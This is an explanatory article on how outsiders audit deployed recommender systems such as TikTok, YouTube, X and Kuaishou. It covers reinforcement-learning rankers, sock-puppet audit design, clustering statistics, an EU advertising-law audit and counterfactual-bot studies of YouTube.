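# Auditing deployed recommender systems from outside the company, and what it teaches about auditing AI agents

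## How a deployed recommender learns, and what an outsider can see

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, such as the next video on TikTok or YouTube, the posts in the "For You" feed on X, or the products in a shopping app. Because a phone screen shows only one or two items from a catalogue that may hold millions, the recommender determines most of what its users see. Companies guard the code, training data and logs as trade secrets, so researchers, journalists and others who want to know what a feed shows people rely on external audits, which are studies of a system's behaviour by people who do not work for its operator. Most of these auditors have only black-box access, meaning they can supply inputs and observe outputs but cannot see the code, weights, logs or training data. Auditors of AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using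 tools and acting on their surroundings) often have much the same limits on their access.

### One cycle of a video feed

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, is a good example because its engineers publish in unusual detail. More than 400 million people use it each day, for over two hours on average, according to *SWIM* (2026), a paper on the last step of the app's recommendation process.

When a user finishes a video, the app requests more. According to Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the recommender receives more than 400,000 such requests per second and must answer each in less than half a second. No model can evaluate a billion-scale catalogue in that time, so recommenders have traditionally used a cascade. Fast, crude models retrieve a pool of candidates, a pre-ranking model thins the pool, and a slower, more accurate model ranks what remains. In the production setting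 that *UniFormer* (2026) describes, Kuaishou scores 512 candidates per request.

The score is usually a blend of forecasts. X (2026), in the README file that accompanies its published code, lists fifteen things a user might do on seeing a post, from liking it to blocking its author. A model estimates the probability of each, and the score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. Other rules then adjust the order. X marks down repeated posts by the same author. Kuaishou builds about 70 possible lists from 60 candidates and shows the one that a final model scores highest.

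The user then watches a cooking video to the end and swipes away from a football clip after two seconds, without pressing any buttons. The app logs both responses as engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as watch time, likes, shares and follows. Software pairs each response with the model's inputs when it selected the video to make a training example, and the company retrains the model on millions of these examples. The next time she opens the app, her history is longer and the model is slightly different.

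The log covers only the videos the recommender displayed, so nobody finds out how the user would have liked the others. Today's selections determine tomorrow's training data, which shapes tomorrow's selections, while the user's own habits change in response to what she has seen. This feedback loop causes much of the difficulty in auditing recommenders.

### Predicting the next click and maximising reward

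Reinforcement learning (RL) means training a system to choose actions that maximise reward accumulated over time. In a video feed, the *state* is the data the recommender has about the user at that moment, mainly the history of videos and responses. The *action* is the video, or page of videos, it shows. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action based on the state, usually by giving each video a probability. The *reward* is a number that engineers compute from the user's response. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) trains a music recommender on logged data. The reward for a track is 1 if the listener likes it, plus a tenth of the fraction played.

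A recommender can do without any of this. A click predictor estimates how likely the user is to click on a given video now, and the feed displays whatever scores highest. An RL system seeks the policy with the largest expected total:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the current video, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Matveev and colleagues set γ to 0.9, so a like ten tracks later counts about a third as much as a like now.

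A click predictor and a long-horizon policy can rank the same items differently, as some invented numbers show. A car-crash clip has a 30% chance of a click, but most people then close the app, and the discounted value of everything that follows is 0.5 clicks. A cooking lesson has a 20% chance, but people who see it tend to stay, and what follows is worth 1.1 clicks. The click predictor ranks the crash first. The long-horizon policy adds the later clicks and ranks the lesson first, by 1.3 to 0.8. That may be an improvement here, but the same arithmetic favours whatever starts the longest binge, and it can in principle reward a system for changing what users want.

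The length of time over which rewards are summed matters as much as the method. Matveev and colleagues sum them only to the end of a session, an unbroken run of recommended tracks. A policy that maximised reward over many sessions would have to count whether the user comes back next week, a signal that arrives late and is hard to attribute to any one video.

### Which deployed systems use reinforcement learning

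The best-known early case is YouTube. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018; presented at a conference in early 2019) describes putting REINFORCE, a standard RL algorithm, into production over a catalogue of millions of videos. A video that the user did not click received zero reward, and the long-term reward added up activity over the following 4 to 10 hours. However, the RL model was only one component of the recommender. It was one of many candidate generators, and a separate ranking model scored all their suggestions before any reached the screen.

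The same paper has the clearest demonstration of the feedback loop. Chen and colleagues imagined ten items worth 1 to 10 points each, and an old recommender that had mostly displayed the worst ones. A new policy trained on the old one's logs without correction chooses each item in proportion to its value times how often the old system displayed it. Under that formula, the best item gets under 5% of the recommendations, and items of middling value get the most. The remedy, *off-policy correction*, multiplies each logged example by π/β, the new policy's probability of choosing the item divided by the old one's. In a live test on YouTube, the correction nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the most-suggested videos, and total viewing time did not change significantly.

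A second Google team addressed the problem of recommending several items at once. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) noted that most practical recommenders predicted only the user's immediate response. The team's method, SlateQ, estimates a long-term value for each item, then combines these into a value for the whole page using a model of which item the user will pick. In a live test on the YouTube homepage, they reported significantly more engagement than with the system that considered only immediate responses. Both papers are good evidence about YouTube around 2018 and 2019, but only weak evidence about how it works in 2026.

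The fullest record from recent years comes from Kuaishou. Its OneRec system replaces the cascade with a single generative model. It represents each video as a code of three tokens and generates the code of the next video much as a language model generates the next word. By June 2025 it handled about a quarter of requests on the company's two main apps. Its reinforcement learning stage used a random 1% of users. For each user, the model generated 512 videos, and a separate reward model scored each video from predicted clicks, likes, watch time and other responses. Training then made the model more likely to generate the videos that scored above average and less likely to generate those that scored below.

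Two months later, the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) described rewards based on users' actual behavior. The system compares the time a user spent on a video with that user's history on videos of similar length. Videos in the top quarter of a training batch by this measure count +1, videos on which the user pressed "dislike" count −1, and all others count zero. Kuaishou also tracks whether users stay active over seven days to measure success in its tests, but this reward doesn't include that.

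So a system can use RL and still optimise reward over only a single video. Matveev and colleagues criticise deployments such as OneRec for this, writing that these align the recommender with its reward model and do not optimise long-term reward. Anyone would need to check the reward and the horizon before concluding that a system trained by reinforcement learning plans ahead to keep users hooked.

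The choice of reward changes the feed. In a Kuaishou test on the main app, a version of OneRec-V2 with the reward model raised comments by 15.5% over the first OneRec, while a version that relied on play time raised them by 0.9% but did slightly better on time spent in the app. Using OneRec-V2 to answer every request from a small test group also had the side effect of reducing views of newly uploaded videos, by 45% on the main app and 37% on its lighter version. An outsider watching a few accounts could hardly have noticed that drop.

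Kuaishou has since applied the approach to shopping. In *OneMall*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a recommender for products, videos and live streams in which the ranking model supplies the reward for training the retrieval model. They report that it serves over 400 million daily users. But Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Kuaishou, found in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* that applying RL directly to such models often makes training unstable and recommendations worse. They tested their remedy on public benchmarks, so their paper is not evidence of another deployment.

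X, by contrast, published new ranking code on 20 January 2026, after Elon Musk had promised to release it and to do so again every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The 15 May 2026 version of the README describes the whole process, from candidate posts to the finished feed. The model predicts engagement and the code adds up the weighted predictions, and the README doesn't mention reinforcement learning.

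A recommender can also change very fast without RL. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of that name built by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Its models predict user behaviour and keep training after deployment on a live stream of clicks and likes. Every few minutes, the training machines send changed parameters to the machines that serve users, starting with those tied to particular users and items. This online retraining uses fresher data for the same prediction task and doesn't optimise a sum of future rewards. Liu and colleagues name BytePlus Recommend as the product that runs on Monolith, so their paper is only indirect evidence about TikTok's own feed.

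### Why the feed does not reveal the method

An outsider usually cannot tell which of these methods produced a feed. Suppose someone watches five cooking videos, and twelve of their next twenty recommendations are about cooking. A click predictor with frozen parameters would produce that result, because viewing history is one of its inputs. A model retrained in the meantime would also produce it, as would an RL policy whose training data showed that cooking videos keep people in the app longer. An outsider would need to know the training objective to tell them apart, and trade secrecy covers that information.

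An outsider may not be able to tell which system produced a feed. In mid-2025, OneRec handled one in four Kuaishou requests and the old cascade handled most of the rest, while experiments also ran on 5% of traffic. Two identical accounts could be placed in different arms of a test and receive different feeds, and an auditor could not tell why from the accounts alone. Auditors can report what a feed showed on a given date in a given country, but they need the company's own documents to support claims about how the system learned.

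Test inputs are harder to choose for a personalised feed than for a fixed classifier, which an auditor can test on a fixed list of cases. The feed responds to a user's whole history, which its own earlier recommendations helped to shape. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the space to search therefore consists of every path a user might take, which nobody can cover. The auditor also cannot return an account to an earlier state and try a different path.

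### Three things that change

When a feed looks different in March from how it looked in January, there are three candidates for what moved.

*Feed drift* is the change in what an account is shown as its history grows. For example, someone with a new account might linger on dieting videos on Monday and find that they fill half the feed by Friday, though the company has changed nothing.

*System change* is change in the recommender itself, through updates or retraining, that affects many accounts at once. For example, the company might raise the weight on shares overnight, and thousands of feeds would show more arguments the next morning, including feeds whose owners had not opened the app for a week.

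*User change* is a change in a person's preferences, beliefs or habits that the recommendations caused. For example, someone with no interest in fishing might buy a rod after the recommender shows them fishing videos for a month.

In practice, feed drift, system change and user change overlap. If a recommender takes in new parameters every few minutes, a week-long study of feed drift can't separate it from system change unless comparison accounts run at the same time. User change is even harder to study with automated accounts, because they have no preferences to alter.

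*Amplification* is how much more exposure the recommender gives some content than a stated baseline, such as a chronological feed, would give it.

### Five levels of access

What an auditor can learn depends on what the auditor can reach, and it helps to go from the easiest access to the hardest.

**Public pages**, which include company papers, help pages and released code, are open to anyone and show how the operator describes the system. These descriptions can be detailed, as in Kuaishou's papers, but they can also be incomplete. X's README gives the scoring formula but not the values of the weights, and the trained model released with the code is a miniature with two layers. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research judges the release less transparent than it first appears. He notes that earlier versions of the code openly showed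 a preference for Musk's posts, whereas a transformer model now controls the selection. Any preference in that model would be in its trained parameters, so reading the code would not reveal it.

**Sock-puppet accounts** are accounts that researchers run, and usually automate, to imitate users. They let researchers test, under controlled conditions, how the recommender responds to a given kind of behaviour. Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024, just after the US election, and used a language model to decide what each account would like or follow. They could keep an account's behaviour rules the same and change only the age, gender or location that X could see, to test how X used that one fact. The experiment cannot show how many real people get feeds like those the accounts received.

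**Donated records** show what actual people received. In data donation, users give researchers their own platform records or a recording of what they were shown, so both the behaviour and the feed are real. But recruiting is expensive, the volunteers may not be typical users, and each has years of history that the researcher can't fully see or reset. If a volunteer's feed is full of politics, the researcher can't tell from the records alone whether she or the recommender put it there.

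**Company data** means the operator's own logs across all users, which European law now gives approved researchers a way to access. Researchers can use these logs to measure how common something is, and among which users. Most volunteer panels would miss a harm that reaches one teenager in five thousand, but the logs would show it. However, they only record what happened under the recommender running at the time.

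**Internal experiments** measure what the recommender causes. The operator randomly assigns users to different versions of the feed and compares the results. Companies do this routinely. Kuaishou gave OneRec-V2 5% of traffic for a week, and Pinterest, in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), describes tests on 1.5% of its home feed over three to four weeks. Outsiders seldom take part. Morosini and colleagues rate platform-run experiments as the strongest evidence about cause and effect, but also as rare and subject to the platform's discretion. Their examples are X's comparison of algorithmic and chronological feeds and a set of field experiments at Meta. The operator also chooses which outcomes to measure. Kuaishou's and Pinterest's tests counted minutes, clicks and returning users. A week of such figures, even from millions of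 people, would not show whether a year of using the feed had changed what they believe.

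## How a sock-puppet audit works

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers create fake users, make some behave differently from the rest, and compare their feeds. The name comes from *Auditing Algorithms* by Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), who adapted the method from studies of racial discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed "audit studies" to detect discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compared the replies. Sandvig and colleagues suggested replacing the invented applicants with computer programs that pose as users.

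"Auditing Algorithms" (Sandvig et al., 2014) considers sock-puppet audits as one of five designs. It predicts that US computer-crime law will make fake accounts too risky, and it describes paying real people to act as testers as more promising. Sock puppets became a standard method anyway, because a program can repeat the same behaviour on as many accounts as researchers can create.

### The question and the accounts

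An audit needs a question narrow enough to test by comparing groups of accounts. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked how well TikTok users can get rid of a topic they no longer want to see. Some of their accounts skipped videos on the topic, others marked those videos "Not Interested", and baseline accounts skipped everything. Each account scrolled through 200 videos per phase, and the team ran the experiment five times for each of three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting.

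An audit is hard to repeat when it depends on a passing event. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat a 2022 audit by Boeker and Urman in which the sock-puppet accounts looked for videos about a sports event held that year. Three years later, TikTok was unlikely to recommend such videos, so the team had to choose new interests.

The accounts then have to start blank. The main error is *carry-over*, in which traces of one account's history affect another's feed. Kaplan and colleagues created six new accounts for each experiment, reset the advertising identifier and app data on each simulated phone, and denied TikTok access to the contact list. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each sock puppet only once.

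Location and device determine which version of the platform the audit tests. Researchers usually set the country with a proxy server, which relays their traffic through a machine there. Mosnar and colleagues found that some of their proxies were not in the country the provider had stated. *Empire Amplifier* avoided the problem by running its machines in Kyrgyzstan.

Most TikTok audits use the website, because browsers are easy to automate, but about two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices. Kaplan and colleagues automated the mobile app instead, and they write that nobody knows whether the recommender behaves the same way on both. After their own audit, Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The records matched the accounts' viewing history almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts.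 They were also missing for ordinary accounts used only through the website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected. If a web audit finds that following a creator has little effect, the reason may be that the follow never registered.

### Conditioning

Conditioning, the stage in which an account shows the platform a chosen interest, can fail. Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, first had accounts passively watch large numbers of left-leaning or right-leaning election videos, but their feeds barely changed. They then had each account search for five partisan channels by name and watch ten videos from each, every day for three days. Before measuring anything, they checked the recommendations and found that 17 of the 20 accounts had acquired the intended leaning.

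That check is good practice, but it means the 17 accounts were ones whose politics TikTok had evidently detected. Their results can show whether TikTok treats such accounts differently, but not how often a real partisan's feed reaches that state.

The other danger is an unrealistic script. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), a language model read the description and transcript of each video. The program then watched to the end, liked and bookmarked every video that matched the account's topic and stance, and skipped the rest, which is more consistent than most people are. Scripts can also send the wrong signal by accident. Mosnar and colleagues found earlier audits in which the accounts had watched a smaller share of the videos they were supposed to like than of the others.

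KInIT's *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) comes from the Kempelen Institute in Bratislava, which also produced the audits by Mosnar's and Pecher's teams. It warns that if a program takes more than a few seconds to assess a 10-second video, the recommender may count the delay as interest. The recommender would then personalize the account's feed around whatever the language model found hard to classify.

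### Recording and labelling the feed

During observation, the accounts scroll for a fixed time or number of videos while software records what appears. The recording must not influence the feed. Kaplan and colleagues needed each video's web address. The app reveals it through the "Share" button, but pressing the button might register as interest, so they read the address from the app's network traffic instead.

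People or a model then have to label the items. Pecher and colleagues used 68 accounts with US proxies to collect more than 80,000 different videos in September 2025 and January 2026. That was far too many to label by hand, so they used GPT-4.1, which identified topics with 95% to 98% accuracy on a test set of 350 videos. They found the test videos for the polarising topics with searches such as "proof earth is flat", which probably produced clearer cases than a real feed would. Yan and Wu measured 84% accuracy when they used GPT-4o to sort short political comments.

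A highly accurate model can still badly miscount videos on a rare topic. Suppose 20 of 1,000 videos are about vaccines, and the model finds all 20 but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It classifies 98% of the videos correctly but flags about 40 as vaccine videos, twice the true number. Pecher and colleagues found that all of their model's topic errors were false positives like these.

Their audit also used the same labels twice, first to decide what each account would watch and then to measure its feed. If the labelling model mistakes cookery videos for vaccine videos, the account will like them, the recommender will supply more, and the audit will wrongly show the feed shifting towards vaccines. A separate set of human labels would reveal the error. KInIT recommends checking a random sample by hand and improving the labelling model if its accuracy falls below a set threshold, such as 90%.

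### Comparison with control accounts

Two accounts that do the same things will see different videos. Mosnar and colleagues measured this difference in January and February 2025, using pairs of identical accounts with US proxies. For each pair of videos they compared, they divided the number of shared hashtags by the total number of distinct hashtags across both videos. The average overlap was 10% between the two accounts' feeds and about 20% between videos within a single feed. About three years earlier, Boeker and Urman had found a 35% overlap between feeds.

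An auditor who compared one conditioned account with one control would therefore find very different feeds even if the conditioning had done nothing. To avoid mistaking this variation for an effect, the auditor can run several accounts of each kind at the same time and check whether feeds differ more between groups than within them. Yan and Wu made this comparison for the comments shown under 65 political videos in April 2025. Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts saw nearly the same comments, but for some videos the order differed more between the two groups than within them.

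Running the accounts at the same time also protects against changes in the recommender and in the supply of videos, since these should affect both groups. It doesn't protect against the platform's own experiments, which may affect only some accounts. Using more accounts helps, because chance should spread the affected ones across both groups. Kaplan and colleagues reduced differences in history by copying one account's viewing record onto several new accounts before changing the new accounts' behaviour.

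### Accounts lost to bot detection

Platforms try to remove automated accounts, for good reasons, but this leaves audits with missing data. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of their audit and 15 more after it, most of them accounts that had only watched videos. In Italy, TikTok banned accounts so quickly that the team could not run the audit there. Mosnar and colleagues suspect that their faulty proxies were partly to blame for the bans. A later audit by Pecher and colleagues lost none of its 68 accounts.

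A platform removes accounts because of how they behave, and their behaviour also shapes their feeds, so removals can bias an audit's results. Random losses would only make the results less precise. Suppose 20 accounts show an interest in gambling. Ten get feeds that are 50% gambling and ten get feeds that are 10% gambling, for an average of 30%. The platform then bans five of the first ten because they watch so many videos to the end. The remaining 15 average 23%, and the auditor can't detect the bias from their data.

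Auditors can limit the damage by reporting how many accounts they started with, how many they lost, and from which groups. They can also calculate the highest and lowest results the missing accounts could have produced. In the gambling example, if the five lost feeds had contained anywhere from 0% to 100% gambling, the true average would lie between 17.5% and 42.5%. That range is wide, but it fairly reflects what the auditors know. An account that the platform has quietly restricted is harder to deal with, because it stays in the data and looks like any other.

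### Why the account is the unit of analysis

Audits often report thousands of videos from a few dozen accounts. The videos in one feed are not independent observations, because each depends on the same account's history. If an account happens to linger on a poker clip on the first day, it may receive gambling videos all week.

Statisticians measure this clustering with the within-account correlation, ρ, which describes how much more alike two videos from the same feed are than two videos from different feeds. It is 0 if feeds are interchangeable and 1 if each feed contains only one kind of video. With *m* videos per account, the design effect is:

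design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of videos by the design effect gives the number of independent videos that would carry the same information. Suppose 20 accounts see 500 videos each, with a correlation of just 0.05 between videos within each account. The design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.05 = 25.95, so the 10,000 videos carry the information of about 385 independent ones. If 30% of the videos are about gambling, an auditor who treats them all as independent will report a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 4.6 points.

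Having each account scroll for longer barely increases the effective sample. Doubling the videos per account to 1,000 raises it from 385 to only 393, and it cannot exceed 400 however many videos each account sees. Doubling the number of accounts instead raises it to about 771.

The same reasoning matters even more when an audit compares groups, because the researcher assigns a behaviour to each account, and that one assignment affects every video in the account's feed. With only one account in each group, the researcher cannot separate the effect of the behaviour from chance differences between the feeds, however many videos they contain. A simple solution is to calculate one number for each account, such as the share of its videos about gambling, and run the statistical test on those numbers.

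In *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak (2026) ran 1,000 signed-out sock puppets on YouTube in each of 18 conditions and calculated the change in harmful recommendations separately for each puppet. Reordering or replacing harmful recommendations before the puppet chose a video lowered the harmful share after 30 rounds from 4.70% to 4.16%. An audit with 20 accounts could not have detected a difference that small. According to KInIT's description of the Pecher audit, that team instead added together the video counts of accounts with the same interest before calculating shares, which hides how much those accounts differed.

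### How design choices change the result

Audits of YouTube have contradicted one another for years. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded in 2019 that its recommendations favoured mainstream content, while Ribeiro and colleagues found in 2020 that they led towards extreme content. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (2024), Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand tested whether audit methods could produce such disagreements.

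Each of their sock puppets first watched 32 conditioning videos. These were either fringe videos, with about 25,000 views on average, or popular videos on the same subjects, with about 5.9 million. The puppet then opened a starting video, either a fringe one with 7,100 views or a popular one with 3.8 million, and followed recommendations for ten steps. Five identical puppets took different paths from the same starting video, together mapping one "tree" of recommendations. The team collected 96 trees, changing one design choice at a time. They ran the versions they were comparing within seconds of each other.

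For each pair of designs, they measured how popular the recommended videos were, how many different channels they came from, and how similar their subjects were. The effect is how much more trees from different designs differed from each other than trees from the same design did.

| Choice varied | Effect on average views (millions) | 95% interval | Other measures affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning videos, with a popular starting video | 0.84 | 0.34 to 1.33 | None |
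| Conditioning videos, with a fringe starting video | 1.82 | 1.46 to 2.19 | Subject |
| Starting video, after popular conditioning | 1.51 | 0.73 to 2.31 | Subject |
| Starting video, after fringe conditioning | 2.87 | 2.68 to 3.05 | Channels, subject |
| Signed-in account or browser cookies only | 0.05 | −0.90 to 0.99 | None |
| Viewing history cleared or kept | 2.65 | 1.82 to 3.46 | Subject |
| Watching 100% or 50% of each video | −0.29 | −0.86 to 0.28 | None |
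| Watching 50% or 25% | −1.03 | −3.52 to 1.53 | None |
| Watching 25% or 10% | −0.85 | −2.10 to 0.43 | None |
| Clicking a video or loading its address | 0.02 | −0.59 to 0.64 | None |
| Following the first or last recommendation | 0.16 | −0.65 to 0.98 | Subject |
| First step or tenth step | 5.86 | 5.04 to 6.67 | Channels, subject |

The number of steps mattered most. Recommendations at the first step averaged 13.7 million views, and those at the tenth averaged 6.0 million. The entropy of the channels fell from 4.59 to 3.12 bits, roughly equivalent to going from 24 equally common channels to 9. Auditors of the same recommender could therefore report that YouTube promotes popular and varied videos if they stopped after one step, or that it leads into a narrowing niche if they continued for ten.

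The starting video also tended to matter more than the 32 conditioning videos before it, which Chandio and colleagues call a recency bias. An audit may therefore spend days building an account's history and then mostly measure how the recommender responds to the last video the account opened. They add that two earlier audits, which used different starting videos, watch times and ways of keeping an account's history, disagreed about whether YouTube leaned left or right. They showed that design choices can produce contradictory results, but they did not rerun those two audits, so they did not show that design choices caused this disagreement. They also used only one popular and one fringe starting video, so some of the effect may come from other differences between the two.

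The evidence is less certain for the choices that seemed not to matter. Chandio and colleagues conclude that auditors can save money by using browser cookies instead of accounts and by watching only part of each video. But most of these comparisons used four trees of each kind, and the intervals are wide. The interval for watching 50% or 25% of a video includes shifts as large as some they consider important elsewhere. They also report no significant difference between following the first recommendation and the last, although their interval for subject similarity excludes zero.

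Li and colleagues later cited the watch-time result to justify having their YouTube puppets watch each conditioning video for 30 seconds. The result may not hold on other platforms. On TikTok in early 2025, Mosnar and colleagues found that playing videos of interest four times personalised the feed much more strongly than playing them once.

They also found that the choice of measure could reverse a conclusion. Personalised feeds should drift towards less popular videos, so they compared play counts in the first and second halves of each feed. Play counts fell by 2% for accounts that watched randomly chosen videos longer than the rest, and by 38% for the controls, which would suggest that watching longer reduced personalisation. When they compared hashtags instead, watching longer appeared to be the strongest signal. Auditors can guard against this by choosing the measure before they see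 the data and reporting any others they tried.

### An audit aimed at a legal question

Article 28(2) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits online platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. The Act defines an advertisement as content that someone pays the platform to promote. If a make-up company pays an influencer instead, the resulting video falls outside the ban. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) used sock puppets to test whether TikTok obeys the ban and how it treats the advertising that the ban leaves out.

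The researchers first read TikTok's advertising rules and looked through about 50 videos by 15 influencers to decide which kinds of advertising to count. They then created a pair of accounts for each of four topics: beauty, fitness, gaming and politics. In each pair, one account was registered as a minor aged 16 or 17 and the other as an adult aged 20 or 21. Both had the same gender and interest, so the main difference was whether the user was legally a minor. TikTok knew their ages only from the birth dates entered at registration. The accounts used the desktop website through German proxies in December 2025. On the first day, each account searched for its topic until it had watched 25 relevant videos or assessed 51. Each then used the "For You" feed for an hour a day for ten days, with both accounts in a pair running at the same time.

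A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, examined three frames from each video. It sorted advertising into formal advertisements bought from TikTok, commercial videos that the creator had labelled, and commercial videos with no label. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model's classification about 90% of the time. The team dropped the pair of politics accounts because their feeds had filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, which neither the model nor the researchers could classify reliably. That left six accounts, 7,095 videos and 1,346 advertisements.

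| Account | Videos seen | Formal ads matching its interest | Other ads matching its interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 651 | 1 of 21 | 136 of 148 |
| Beauty, adult | 1,088 | 2 of 6 | 154 of 240 |
| Fitness, minor | 876 | 0 of 0 | 40 of 45 |
| Fitness, adult | 2,341 | 58 of 301 | 214 of 233 |
| Gaming, minor | 868 | 3 of 7 | 41 of 44 |
| Gaming, adult | 1,271 | 49 of 208 | 82 of 93 |

A fitness account might see some fitness advertising regardless of what it watched, so Solarova and colleagues subtracted a baseline, the share of advertisements on the same topic seen by accounts of the same age with other interests. For the minor's account interested in beauty, 91.9% of the commercial videos, labelled and unlabelled, were about beauty, compared with 5.6% for the other two minors' accounts. That is a profiling effect of 86 percentage points, and the effect ranged from 84 to 93 points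 across the three minors' accounts. The law allows platforms to target formal advertisements at adults, but for those the effect was only 10 to 16 points.

Solarova and colleagues tested these differences by treating each advertisement as an independent observation, and most of the results were highly significant. But there was only one account for each combination of age and interest, so the test could not measure how much the feeds of two 16-year-old beauty fans would differ by chance. The better evidence is that all six accounts showed the same pattern, with gaps of at least 60 points. Neither chance differences between feeds nor labelling errors of around 10% are likely to explain that.

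The meaning of the gap is less certain. A recommender that sends beauty videos to someone who likes them will also send her undisclosed beauty ads, whether or not it can identify them as ads. The adults' feeds showed much the same thing. The audit therefore supports the legal argument that the ban misses most of the personalised advertising these accounts saw, but it does not show that TikTok singles out minors for it.

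Solarova and colleagues also conclude that TikTok's formal advertising complies with the ban, but the evidence for this is much thinner. The three minors' accounts saw only 28 formal advertisements in total, 21 of them on one account. The fitness account saw none, which suggests that TikTok shows minors fewer formal advertisements but doesn't show how it chooses them. Three of the gaming account's seven advertisements matched its interest. That result passed the significance test, but the researchers set it aside because the numbers were so small.

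## Separating the recommender's effect from the user's choices

A feed depends on the recommender's rules and on what the user has already done. If a conservative's YouTube homepage has more right-wing videos than a progressive's, YouTube may be pushing each user towards their own side or just supplying more of what they chose to watch. Comparing the two feeds can't show which. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 automated accounts in six political groups. The researchers registered all of them as men aged 30 to 40, so age and gender can't explain differences between the groups' feeds. But each group watched different videos, so any difference still reflects both the recommender's rules and what the accounts had watched.

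To separate the recommender's effect from the user's choices, an auditor needs a counterfactual, which here means what the same user would have watched without recommendations. Records of what real people watched don't include this, or the recommendations those people declined. Bots that accept every recommendation don't provide the counterfactual either. Suppose 20% of the videos such a bot watches are far-right. That counts against the recommender if the person the bot imitates would otherwise have watched 10%, and in its favour if she would have watched 40%.

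*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to show that audits can mislead when their bots follow recommendations regardless of taste. The simulation had 600 users spread across the political spectrum and 600 items in five topics, with the far-left and far-right topics appealing strongly to only a few users. The recommender offered each user 20 items that the most similar users had consumed. When new users picked from these at random, the extreme topics took up a growing share of their recommendations wherever they started. For users who began with one far-right item, the far-right share rose from about 13%, roughly its share of the catalogue, to about 17% after 20 steps. When users instead picked according to their own tastes, they consumed less extreme material on average than if they had chosen freely from the whole catalogue.

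The same recommender therefore seemed to radicalise when tested with bots and to moderate when used by people. This happened because the topics appealed to few users, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues expect the same result for a harmless niche such as Japanese carpentry. Their model is very simple and they ran it with one set of parameters, so it shows only that two apparently contradictory findings about YouTube could both be true. Still, it gives auditors a reason to model the user as carefully as the feed.

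### Counterfactual bots on YouTube

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) built the missing comparison from real viewing records in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*. The research company Nielsen had collected the records by tracking the desktop browsing of a panel of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. The team divided the more active members' YouTube viewing into histories of 120 videos and gave every video the political score of its channel. Scores averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.08, and anything above 0.16 counted as far right.

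Each experiment used four logged-in accounts. All four began by watching the same 60 videos that one panel member had watched, so that YouTube had four identical histories to work from. One account, the control, then went on to that person's next 60 videos. The other three dropped the person's record and took only recommendations. One always played the "up next" video, another chose at random from the top 30 videos in the sidebar, and the last chose at random from the top 15 on the homepage. The difference between the control and a rule-following account is the part of the person's viewing that the recommender alone would not have produced:

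preference = score of videos the person watched − score of videos the rule-following bot watched

A positive number means that the person's own viewing was further right than the recommendations.

The team ran this for 125 histories, 32 from people with centrist news diets and 93 from people who watched far-right channels. The far-right group made up 1.12% of all histories, so a random sample would have included almost none. The researchers sorted people by their first 60 videos only, so that they weren't selecting people for watching far-right videos in the second half. With repeats, the experiment produced 1,304 runs in early 2023.

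The gap was positive under all three rules, at 0.029 for "up next", 0.016 for the random sidebar choice and 0.047 for the homepage. These gaps are between a fifth and three fifths of a standard deviation. The regression used to estimate them also controlled for the mix of videos in the first half. Each extra far-right video in that half widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so twenty of them would add roughly 0.05. The difference between person and bot was small for centrists. Another experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

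Hosseinmardi and colleagues also used the design to investigate why people who watch several far-right videos close together tend to watch more of them afterwards, which viewing records had not explained. Such a binge apparently signalled a change in what the person wanted, rather than causing the recommender to overreact. When the bots watched the same videos and then followed recommendations, the difference between their viewing and the person's later viewing grew as the binge got longer, from two videos to four.

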